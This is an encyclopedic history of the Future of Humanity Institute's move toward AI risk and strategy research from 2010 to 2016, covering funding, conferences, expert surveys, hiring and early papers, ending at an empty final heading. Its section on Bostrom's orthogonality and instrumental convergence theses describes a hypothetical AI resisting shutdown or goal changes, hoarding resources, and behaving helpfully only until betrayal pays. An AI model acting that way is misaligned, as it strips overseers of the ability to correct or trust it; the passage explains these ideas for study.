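# The Future of Humanity Institute's turn toward AI strategy research, 2010–2016

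## The institute and its subjects before 2010

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a small research group at the University of Oxford that studied the long-term prospects of humanity. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in 2024. In its first years, its researchers wrote mostly about the ethics of human enhancement, disasters that could end civilisation, and how to reason with little evidence. They were interested in artificial intelligence (AI) from the start, but it was a lower priority. Between 2010 and 2016, AI became their main subject, and they moved from asking whether very advanced AI would be dangerous to asking what laboratories, governments and funders should do about it, and in what order.

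### Terms

Bostrom defined *existential risk* in a 2002 paper, three years before the institute was founded. The term covers human extinction and any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count even if it killed no one. *Global catastrophic risk* is a looser term that includes disasters from which humanity might recover, such as a pandemic that kills a hundred million people. *Superintelligence* means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every domain, so a program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify.

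*AI safety* is technical research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend, such as how to build a system that lets its operators switch it off. *AI strategy* is research on how present choices by laboratories, governments and funders affect the long-term outcome of AI. One strategy question, which engineering alone will not settle, is whether it would be safer for one project to hold a long lead or for several to be closely matched. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* (2016) lists safety and strategy as separate research areas. A *policy push* is an organised campaign to get governments to adopt particular laws or limits. Academics who answer a ministry's questions or attend a workshop with civil servants are giving advice rather than campaigning, and FHI gave such advice from early on.

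FHI's staff also saw their work as *field-building*. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) describes this as convincing other researchers that a new topic deserves study, showing that progress on it is possible, drawing up research agendas, founding organisations and, ideally, directing money to the field. He adds that the institute favoured "a form of advocacy" once it had an insight worth spreading. Sandberg joined in January 2006 and warns that his history is not unbiased.

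### A three-year grant

FHI's initial funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist and then philanthropist. Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy when Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, told him that Martin planned to fund research on the future. Bostrom took his case to the university's development office. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, repeats a story that Bostrom was seated next to Martin at a dinner for donors, though the details are hazy after twenty years. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford over £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it was enough to pay a few people at FHI for three years. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates the founding to June 2005, but the institute's first achievements report counted from November.

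FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy and the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, a group of interdisciplinary institutes created with a gift from Martin. The School's other institutes had specific topics, while FHI's job was to watch for long-term, overarching ones. According to Sandberg, the School under Ian Goldin also expected an answer to the "so what?" question of how a piece of research could change anything, and it supported policy outreach where there was a good answer. FHI had offices in Littlegate House, which it shared with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics.

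Sandberg and Ough both put the early research staff at three besides Bostrom, while the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists four research fellows arriving during 2006. For half of the period from 2008 to 2010, Bostrom and Sandberg were the whole research staff, because one fellow was on maternity leave and a new one had only just started. None of the researchers had to teach. By the financial year 2008–09, about half the budget came from the School and half from private donors, one of whom gave £161,308 of the roughly £231,000 in donations.

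### Enhancement, catastrophe and method

On the first web page of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom set out four research programmes. Two concerned human enhancement, one on how to maximise human potential and the other on how people judge attempts to do so. Another concerned global catastrophic risks. The last asked how radical technologies would influence the human future, and AI appears once in its description, as an example alongside molecular manufacturing (building things with atomic precision). At a welcome event for the institute, he instead described three streams of work: enhancement, catastrophic risk, and better methods for studying very large questions.

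The institute at first worked mostly on human enhancement. ENHANCE, a project that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, examined the ethics and social effects of enhancement. Its Oxford partners, FHI and the Uehiro Centre, studied cognitive enhancement, meaning ways of improving memory, attention or reasoning. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord developed the reversal test out of the same interest and published it in 2006. When someone objects that raising human intelligence would make the world worse, the test is to ask whether lowering it would make the world better. An objector who thinks that lowering it would also be bad believes that the present level is about the best available, and needs a reason for that belief. Without one, a bias toward the status quo is the likelier explanation.

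Whole brain emulation lies somewhere between enhancement and AI. It means scanning a nervous system and reproducing its functional structure in software, which would produce an intelligent machine without anyone having to work out how to design one. FHI held a workshop on it on 26 and 27 May 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into a 130-page roadmap of the advances it would require in neuroscience and computing. The LessWrong post *Link dump Future of Humanity Institute technical reports* lists the roadmap third among the reports of 2008, after two on catastrophes. Stuart Armstrong's "Utility Indifference", on the control of AI, did not follow until 2010.

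Researchers cannot estimate the rate of human extinction from past cases, because there are none. The Earth's long survival is not reliable evidence that planets are safe, since no one would be left to observe a planet where disaster had struck. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark showed in *Nature* in 2005 how to correct for this effect and still put an upper limit on such risks.

Ord, Sandberg and the philosopher Rafaela Hillerbrand then took up a different difficulty, that of very small probabilities. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

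P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

A safety report on a particle accelerator estimates only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. As an illustration, the report might put this at one in a billion. If one such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster given a mistake is one in ten thousand, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. The same problem applies to any technology that no one has built yet, including AI, because the arguments about it are even weaker.

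Some of this thinking took place in public on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that FHI helped start in November 2006. The forum LessWrong grew out of the blog, which later became the personal blog of the economist Robin Hanson. The two sites supplied a good part of the early audience for arguments about AI.

### The 2008 conference and its survey

On 3 July 2008, Oxford University Press published the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 576-page collection of essays that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. FHI held an international conference of the same name in Oxford from 17 to 20 July. Sandberg regards it as a milestone in building an academic community around these risks. AI was one of several topics, and the speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of superintelligence.

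The organisers passed round an informal questionnaire asking for the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these median answers:

| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
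| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

AI tied with nanotechnology weapons for the highest extinction estimate, just ahead of all wars together. The median for AI was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, while the median for natural pandemics fell from 60% for a million deaths to 0.05% for extinction. Respondents may have found it hard to imagine a superintelligence killing a billion people without going on to kill everyone, but the evidence for this is weak because the medians of two separate questions need not come from the same person.

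Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They also mentioned the availability heuristic (what comes easily to mind seems likelier) and unpacking bias (people give a danger more total probability once someone has split it into parts). In addition, people attending a conference on catastrophe are not a random sample, even of experts. The British government's 2006 Stern Review on climate change assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year for its calculations, or about 9.5% over a century, which is half the survey's figure.

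The survey is therefore worth little as a forecast, but it does show that people in this circle already rated AI as high as any other threat to human survival. Bostrom (2009) likewise listed superintelligent machines, engineered viruses and nanotechnology weapons among the century's most severe existential risks. He treated superintelligence as more distant, however. Speaking about the conference to EarthSky, a science news outlet, he put nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics, despotism and economic collapse high on the list for the near and middle term, and superintelligence among risks from technologies that people "might develop".

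Respondents agreed much less about what to do. Several wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least smaller arsenals, and some discussed a world body, modelled on the UN's climate panel, to study catastrophic risk. They split on AI, nanotechnology and cognitive enhancement. Some wanted governments to avoid funding such technologies, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would have them first and understand the risks. Differential technological development, a policy Bostrom had already named in 2002, fits neither camp. It means slowing the dangerous technologies and speeding up the protective ones.

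On 21 July, the day after the conference, FHI and the Policy Foresight Programme, another Oxford group, held a one-day workshop for academics and policymakers. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Record of the workshop on policy foresight and global catastrophic risks* (2008), Sir Crispin Tickell, who chaired it, asked what governments, particularly the British government, could do immediately to make society more resilient. The participants drew up recommendations, which were advice to government in the sense given above.

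### Papers other academics would recognise

FHI did little academic work on AI in this period. Sandberg says that existential risk from AI was among the dangers that most worried the staff but was not yet a core part of their research. Few mainstream thinkers then expected fast progress in AI, and FHI was a tiny institute with short-term funding that had to keep its place in the university. Members felt strong pressure to write papers that were, in Sandberg's phrase, "academically legible", and sometimes took up less relevant topics to bring in funding. The pressure also affected hiring, because appointment panels included outside faculty members who had to be able to make sense of a candidate's work.

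FHI did well by the usual measures. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, with 32 more in preparation, as well as 43 articles and book chapters and five books. It was later the subject of a case study in Britain's national research assessment, the Research Excellence Framework (REF). *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life* lists the 2005 *Nature* paper and the 2008 book among its evidence, and takes their quality as "evidenced in each case by the place of publication".

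An early Google Scholar count found 59 citations to the 22 journal articles that the institute singled out for 2008–2010, and 39 of them were to a survey of cognitive enhancement by Bostrom and Sandberg. "Probing the Improbable", a paper on flawed safety arguments, came next with five. The enhancement paper had a head start because a draft had been online since 2006, but the gap is still wide. Other academics were reading the institute's work on enhancement, a subject with its own journals and debates, but had hardly begun to read its work on catastrophe.

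In a 2011 comment on LessWrong, Bostrom blamed a lack of unrestricted funds for FHI's work being spread over so many subjects. He wrote that "we have to chase academic funding pots", which meant doing work less relevant to the problems the group cared about. He added that it would be a pity if private donors then held that work against the institute.

The post *Safety culture and the marginal effect of a dollar* made a case for the kind of paper academics respect. It assumed a 10% risk from AI, and supposed that a hundred good papers in the right journals, at $100,000 each, would persuade 30% of AI researchers to take safety seriously. Dividing 0.1 × 0.3 by the total cost of $10 million gives a reduction in risk of three in a billion per dollar, which the post called suspiciously large. Commenters pointed out that researchers who care about safety may not know how to achieve it, that competition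 favours the reckless, and that managers may matter more than engineers. One asked if anybody knew of a case where paying for a run of papers had changed the mind of a whole discipline.

When asked, Bostrom said that "a high fraction" of an unrestricted gift would go to research that the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit devoted to AI risk, would consider relevant.

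## How AI became the main subject, 2010–2012

FHI wound down its work on cognitive enhancement around 2010, even though this was its most cited work among academics and the subject still attracted plenty of academic and public interest. Sandberg gives two reasons for moving on. The debate over the ethics of enhancement had largely settled into several "relatively fixed positions" rather than a consensus, so new papers could add less. Enhancement's likely effect over the following years also looked minor compared with that of AI and catastrophic risk. Sandberg continued to work in the area, for instance on drugs that might strengthen or weaken romantic attachment.

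Writing in 2024, Sandberg describes leaving a subject as normal practice at FHI, which moved on once its field-building had established a topic well enough. These changes of subject were probably less planned than they can seem in hindsight.

### The chapter that outgrew its book

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk that was to include a chapter on AI. According to Sandberg, the chapter soon got "out of hand", because the risks from superintelligent systems, especially AI that could improve itself, turned out to be a much larger subject than Bostrom had expected. The British mathematician I. J. Good had described the possibility of such self-improvement in 1965. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better one still, and this process, called an intelligence explosion, may run so fast that nobody has time to correct a mistake.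 Taking the possibility seriously means asking how quickly it would happen, what the resulting system could do, what it would do if nobody had planned for it, and how its makers could keep control of a system able to outwit them. These questions don't arise for risks such as asteroid impacts.

By January 2011 Bostrom had written at least 125 pages on these questions, and FHI was describing the manuscript as a book on the intelligence explosion. It was published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. FHI also had a study group on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. The group discussed Bostrom's drafts as he wrote them, and some of its discussions led to separate papers.

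Bostrom and his colleagues turned to AI because of how much would be at stake if it succeeded, not because of a breakthrough in the field. They had little evidence that success was near, and the advances in machine learning that surprised even specialists came later in the decade.

### Money for "future technology"

In August 2010 the James Martin 21st Century School approved a new research programme, with Bostrom and the computer scientist Bill Roscoe as directors and the physicist David Deutsch as an adviser. According to the Oxford Martin School's *New integrative research to be developed on future technologies* (2010), its first subjects would be the long-term future of computing, rapid technological change and existential risk. The programme became the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, and the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates its launch to September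 2011.

The School provided £1.2 million for 2012–2014, and a private donor added £225,000. The School's earlier grants to FHI had totalled £1.3 million for 2006–2012, so the new money was about twice as much per year. Bostrom had started the book before the School approved the programme, so the money did not cause his interest in AI. But it spared him some of the chasing after academic funding that he had complained about in 2011, because he now directed a programme whose stated subjects were close to the ones he wanted to study.

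The 2010 announcement did not mention AI. The broad remit of "future technology" let FHI work on superintelligence without the School endorsing the idea, and it left room for other work. The same programme produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's much-quoted estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. The Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, written after the book came out, gives machine superintelligence as the example of a technology the programme studied in detail and lists human enhancement among those it treated more broadly.

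### The Winter Intelligence Conference

FHI held the Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford from 14 to 17 January 2011. Sandberg calls it the institute's first conference explicitly focused on AI, though AI took up only about half of it. The first day was a symposium on a book about the unity of consciousness. On the second, speakers discussed intelligence in groups, emotions and machines. The economist Garett Jones argued that a person's intelligence seems to benefit their society more than them, possibly because it helps people cooperate. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the only talk on AI that day.

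The third day, Sunday, was about the future of machine intelligence. Researchers from Oxford and the University of Michigan described the state of the art in machine vision and learning. According to the conference report quoted in *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence conference*, Moshe Looks of Google talked about very large data sets, which he thought might lead to statistical forms of intelligence quite unlike the traditional picture of AI. Bostrom gave a talk called "Superintelligence: The Control Problem". Yudkowsky closed the day with a talk on why it is not simple to make AI friendly to humans.

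Demis Hassabis spoke straight after Bostrom, who had discussed the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute's programme lists Hassabis's talk as "Combining Systems Neuroscience and Machine Learning to Build AGI", or artificial general intelligence. Systems neuroscience studies how brain circuits produce abilities such as memory, and machine learning produces programs that improve with data, so Hassabis was proposing to use neuroscience to guide machine learning. The programme listed him under University College London, but he had also just co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought three years later and which went on to do research with FHI.

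It is hard to say how far the arguments about risk persuaded the AI researchers present. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was worried about AI, told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell that Looks had advised AI developers at the conference to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". This is one researcher's remark, and Tallinn, who agreed with it, was repeating it four months later.

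On the Monday a smaller group met in the boardroom of the Ashmolean Museum to discuss Bostrom's manuscript. FHI required everyone to read about 125 pages beforehand. The four sessions, called "Leadup", "Powers", "Dynamics" and "Default Outcomes", took up most of the day. Bostrom therefore got detailed criticism of the book more than three years before it came out.

### What the participants expected

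During the Sunday session, FHI handed out a questionnaire, and 35 people returned it, about 41% of those present. Six worked in philosophy, eight in computer science and engineering, and eight in AI and robotics. The rest came from business and other academic fields, from literature to physics. Most had thought about the subject before, and the average respondent claimed close to a minor research interest in it.

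Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can replace humans in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. They asked by what year it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that no global catastrophe stopped progress. Two people's answers implied that it was impossible, and three put the chance of its ever happening at between 50% and 90%. The others gave these years:

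| Chance that it exists | Earliest answer | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Latest answer other than "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

The 2008 questionnaire had asked how likely AI was to kill people. The later one also asked who would build it, which is a question about strategy. Respondents rated industry, academia, and the military or government as the most likely developers, with no significant difference between the three, and gave lower odds to small groups and open-source projects. One respondent pointed out that government AI draws on industry and academia anyway. The report adds that a state would presumably soon take up any breakthrough that looked strategically important.

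Respondents were asked about the consequences and divided their probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", which the form equated with existential catastrophe. They put most of the probability on the two extremes. Many individuals gave high probabilities to both, so the pattern did not come from a disagreement between optimists and pessimists. These respondents thought the outcome was still open, and in their view research on how to influence it could be worthwhile.

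Respondents disagreed about how human-level AI would be built. Of the 32 who answered, eight expected the first one to be a close copy of a brain, twelve expected a design inspired by biology, and twelve expected a completely artificial one. When asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was within five years, they gave answers ranging from emulating a mouse to winning an Oxford Union-style debate.

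One of the forecasts could be checked within weeks. The median respondent gave IBM's Watson computer a 64.5% chance of beating two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and it won. Philosophers were the most doubtful, with a median of 50%, and the general group of academics and business people the most confident, with 70%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Philosophers and AI specialists also did not differ significantly about who would build human-level AI or what would follow. However, the survey included only six philosophers and eight AI specialists, so it could hardly have detected anything but a very large disagreement.

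Sandberg and Bostrom described the exercise as "an informal polling of an already self-selected group". They warned that the sample was small, that some respondents had come in groups and probably shared opinions, and that the questionnaire was simple. People who thought human-level AI absurd were also unlikely to attend a January weekend meeting about it. The results resembled those of a survey at a 2009 conference on AGI, where the median respondent gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) by 2040, and 90% by 2075. But that group was self-selected as well. Sandberg remarked in his blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011) that people who answer such surveys "seem to have a fairly similar mental model". The agreement between the two groups is therefore weak support for either forecast.

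### What an Oxford address was worth

In September 2011 Kaj Sotala, a contributor to LessWrong, was deciding whether to donate to FHI or to the Singularity Institute. *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (Sotala 2011) set out what each had produced over those three years. Sotala took the figures for FHI from its own achievements report and most of those for the Singularity Institute from its blog.

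| | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 22 highlighted journal articles, 34 book chapters, 3 books (two of them new editions) | 15 papers |
| Citations | 59 to the journal articles | 1 |
| Talks and media | 95 lectures and conference talks, about 100 media appearances | Far fewer, by a quick look |
| Work for a wider public | Not counted | About a million words of essays by Yudkowsky; LessWrong, with over a million visitors |
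| Money | About $711,000 (October 2008 to October 2009) | $628,000 (2009) |

The two organizations had similar budgets and, for part of the time, about the same number of full-time staff, so resources do not explain the difference in academic output. Oxford's reputation probably explains a good part of it. FHI listed 23 groups or events to which Bostrom or Sandberg had given policy advice, including the British Home Office, the office of Singapore's prime minister and IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Well-known academics such as the philosopher David Chalmers visited.

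However, most of this work, like the much-cited survey of cognitive enhancement, had little to do with AI. The table leaves out the 15 citations of the roadmap for whole brain emulation, the publication closest to AI. One commenter complained that several people associated with FHI did not seem interested in existential risk. Sotala found FHI's record "a lot more impressive overall" but less focused on AI, and could not say which group deserved the money.

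Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the Singularity Institute, thought it and FHI complemented each other. FHI could lend the subject credibility and attract funding. The Singularity Institute was "less constrained by conservatism or the university system", so it could try odder things, including a very popular piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. Its essays had built an audience that peer-reviewed papers would not have reached, but another commenter observed that other people can cite an academic paper "and be taken seriously".

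In 2011, FHI had published little on AI, but it had the academic standing that the group working on AI largely lacked. The new programme gave FHI the means to publish more on the subject, starting with its choice of hires.

### Hiring for AI

FHI had hired its previous research fellow, Eric Mandelbaum, in 2010 from more than 170 applicants. He was a philosopher of mind whose papers included one on John Locke's answer to whether a man born blind would recognise shapes by sight if cured. A commenter on Sotala's post called such work "ivory-tower". Another, who estimated that a two-year post cost about $200,000, described FHI's past appointments as "some hits and some misses" for existential risk. Mandelbaum left in July 2011 for an ordinary philosophy job.

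Stuart Armstrong, who had written a report on AI control for FHI in 2010, joined in September 2011. Sandberg describes him and Daniel Dewey, who followed in 2012, as technical AI safety researchers. Their arrival changed the character of a group whose regular research staff had been two or three people. FHI also hired outside AI in 2011, when the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler joined.

In January 2012, FHI advertised a three-year fellowship in "Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI", named after Alexander Tamas. The advertisement, which Sandberg (2012) forwarded to the Extropy mailing list, offered between £29,099 and £39,107 a year for a post in the Faculty of Philosophy, open to candidates from computer science, mathematics, philosophy or another suitable field. The fellow would study the foundations, current technical developments, impacts and risks of machine intelligence,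 but would not develop "specific AI applications". Dewey, who held the fellowship, had studied computer science and philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University and worked as a software engineer at Google, and he became a research associate of the Singularity Institute's successor, according to TEDxVienna.

### From invited talks to peer review

FHI held its next large event on AI, a conference on the impacts and risks of AGI, at St Anne's College on 10 and 11 December 2012. It followed the annual AGI conference, which met in Oxford that year, so FHI's audience included people who were trying to build AGI. Müller (2014) reports in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* that the great majority of the roughly 150 people at the AGI conference stayed for FHI's. Bostrom argued in the University of Oxford's *Conference to examine dangers of artificial intelligence* that safety and ethics "cannot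 be sprinkled on later, as mere afterthoughts", and that computer scientists, mathematicians and philosophers needed to work on them together.

The 2011 conference had consisted of invited talks. This time the organisers called for papers and accepted 11 of the 39 they received, after double-blind review. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the keynotes. Nine of the contributions then appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, edited by the philosopher Vincent Müller, who had organised the conference with Bostrom. So many of the submissions were about risks that Müller dropped the word "impacts" from the issue's title.

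Müller also noticed a change of vocabulary. Only one submission had "singularity" in its title or subtitle, and he thought the word was now "pretty much discredited in academic circles" because of its association with techno-optimism and amateurs. Authors wrote instead about "superintelligence" or an "intelligence explosion", which a journal editor could accept more easily. The Singularity Institute had also renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

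But the AGI researchers were a small minority within AI, where, Müller says, nearly all work was on specialised technology. The Future Technology programme co-hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI at St Antony's College on 21 and 22 September 2013, which brought in better-known names. The Future of Humanity Institute (2013) advertised speakers such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the opening keynote, "Rationality and Intelligence". Much of the programme was ordinary philosophy of AI, such as talks on what counts as computation, but the conference brought FHI's staff together with people whose opinion mainstream AI researchers respected.

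Müller was not sure the subject could support serious research yet. Nobody knew what form a superintelligence would take, or whether it would have goals, and he worried that work on its risks might look "more like theological speculation" than science. He still thought cautious progress was better than none. He argued that even a 3% chance of disaster would justify research, just as a 3% chance of a crash would justify getting off a plane.

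A passenger who gets off a plane is certain to avoid its crash, but a researcher in 2012 could not be sure that a paper on superintelligence would make anyone safer. Karnofsky had already raised this difficulty in a 2011 conversation with Tallinn, when he compared AI safety work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn replied that the chance of dying in an AI disaster was a double-digit percentage, so doing nothing would be much worse than starting too early. He compared the work to trying to defuse a bomb. Karnofsky answered that people can know so little about bombs that their ideas are no help to the bomb squad when it comes. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, doubted that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were the right concepts.

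## The first AI papers, 2010–2014

Before FHI turned to AI, Bostrom's *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006) had warned that a superintelligence might become unstoppably powerful, so its designers had to give it human-friendly motives. A sceptic could reasonably ask why a very intelligent machine would not arrive at decent motives by itself, or why a machine with a harmless motive would threaten anyone. In 2012 Bostrom published replies to both questions. Over the next two years he and his colleagues also studied old predictions of AI, asked experts for new ones, and built a mathematical model of a race between AI projects. These papers were specific enough for others to check, and in 2016 an outside researcher found a serious mistake in one of them.

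### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom gave his replies in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which came out in a special issue of *Minds and Machines* that Müller edited. The issue also included an essay by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had been attacking AI researchers' ambitious claims since the 1960s. So the paper reached philosophers of AI, including hostile ones, as well as people who already worried about superintelligence.

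In the *orthogonality thesis*, Bostrom claims that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The name comes from the axes of a graph, which are at right angles, so a point's position along one reveals nothing about its position along the other. One of his examples is an AI that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. More intelligence would give it faster methods, but no reason to want anything else. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

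The main objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is morally right and then want to do it. David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, the objection fails. Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view. Even if moral beliefs can motivate action, a strong enough desire for something else might override them. A machine might also be extremely capable without acquiring moral beliefs, or so alien that it had nothing comparable to human beliefs and desires.

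He also separates intelligence from rationality. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner. Similarly, a machine could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty makes people respond to moral reasons.

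One objection is that Bostrom's thesis is true only by his definition of intelligence, and could be false of a richer kind that includes moral insight. This makes little difference to safety, because a machine that plans better than any human is dangerous if it has bad goals, whether or not philosophers call it fully intelligent. A more serious limit is that the thesis only concerns which minds are possible. Someone can accept it and still expect that machines people build for their own use will usually have tolerable goals. Bostrom thought a goal like calculating pi would probably be easier to build in than human values, but he gave little argument for this.

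The *instrumental convergence thesis* is Bostrom's claim that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. This is why even a machine that calculates pi might not be harmless. It would calculate fewer decimals if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to keep acquiring computers, because more computers would always let it calculate more decimals.

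A modest goal may also be unsafe. An AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to count them repeatedly. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the AI would continue if checking had no downside and no other action was worth more to it.

Bostrom credited the underlying idea to Steve Omohundro, who had described it in 2008 as "basic drives". Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would call that a drive. He also listed exceptions to the pattern. For instance, an agent might change its own goals to become one that keeps its promises, so that others would trust it enough to make deals. He said that the presence of other powerful agents complicated the argument in ways that nobody yet understood. His most alarming examples, such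 as a machine that sends self-copying probes to colonise the universe, assume a superintelligence without serious rivals.

Together, the two theses imply that good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals. If people made helping them the pi machine's best way to get more decimals, it would help them, but only until it expected to get more by destroying them. Unlike Bostrom's 2006 warning, this is a specific claim about how a particular kind of agent would act. A critic can therefore dispute a specific assumption, for example by denying that real AI systems will have fixed final goals.

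Ideas of this kind spread slowly among the people who build AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many still had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were also the least worried. Learning the concepts may have made experts worry, or those who were already worried may have been more likely to learn them.

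### A study of old predictions

Any argument for working on these problems early depends partly on when advanced AI will arrive. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), FHI's Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, then at the Singularity Institute, looked at how earlier predictions had fared. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, also at the Singularity Institute, had collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, and the paper used the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to one year, taking the midpoint where the predictor had given a range.

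The predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, often by fifty years or more. Armstrong and Sotala thought there were good reasons to expect this. Research on expert judgement suggests that people learn to predict well if they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. Nobody had built a human-level AI, so no forecaster had received this feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished insight from "grind", or progress through a lot of ordinary work. Project managers can forecast grind fairly well, but mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Many forecasters had only estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power, without showing that AI needed no new insights.

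They tested two popular jokes about AI forecasts. The first is that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. This seems to be wrong, since only 12 (22%) of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The second is that AI is always about twenty years away, which is soon enough to sound important but too far off to embarrass anyone. The data fit this joke better. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that the experts' expertise had added nothing.

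The paper appeared in the proceedings of the Beyond AI conference. A LessWrong notice with the same title, *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to*, linked to the data and to earlier discussion of the results on the forum. Katja Grace, who worked on AI forecasting at a group called AI Impacts, was using the published spreadsheet for other purposes when she noticed that it had no column separating experts from non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) explained that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each prediction was reached. One of its entries, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who offered a model or an argument were therefore counted as non-experts. I. J. Good and Jürgen Schmidhuber each had entries in both groups.

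Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the mistake, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them:

| Predictors | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different. People trying to build AGI expected it soonest, while half of the predictions from the miscellaneous group put AI more than 75 years away. Armstrong still saw a tendency to favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the miscellaneous one, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". As MIRI pointed out, people who think AI is close are also more likely to publish a prediction about it, and reclassification cannot fix that bias in the sample. The paper's claim about experts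 therefore no longer holds, but its case for wide uncertainty still does, since that rests mainly on the lack of feedback and the spread of the dates.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) then examined five well-known cases one at a time in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. The cases included Dreyfus's criticism of AI and Omohundro's work on AI drives, so they were now examining arguments that FHI itself relied on. The paper appeared in the special issue that Müller edited after the 2012 conference.

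### Asking the experts

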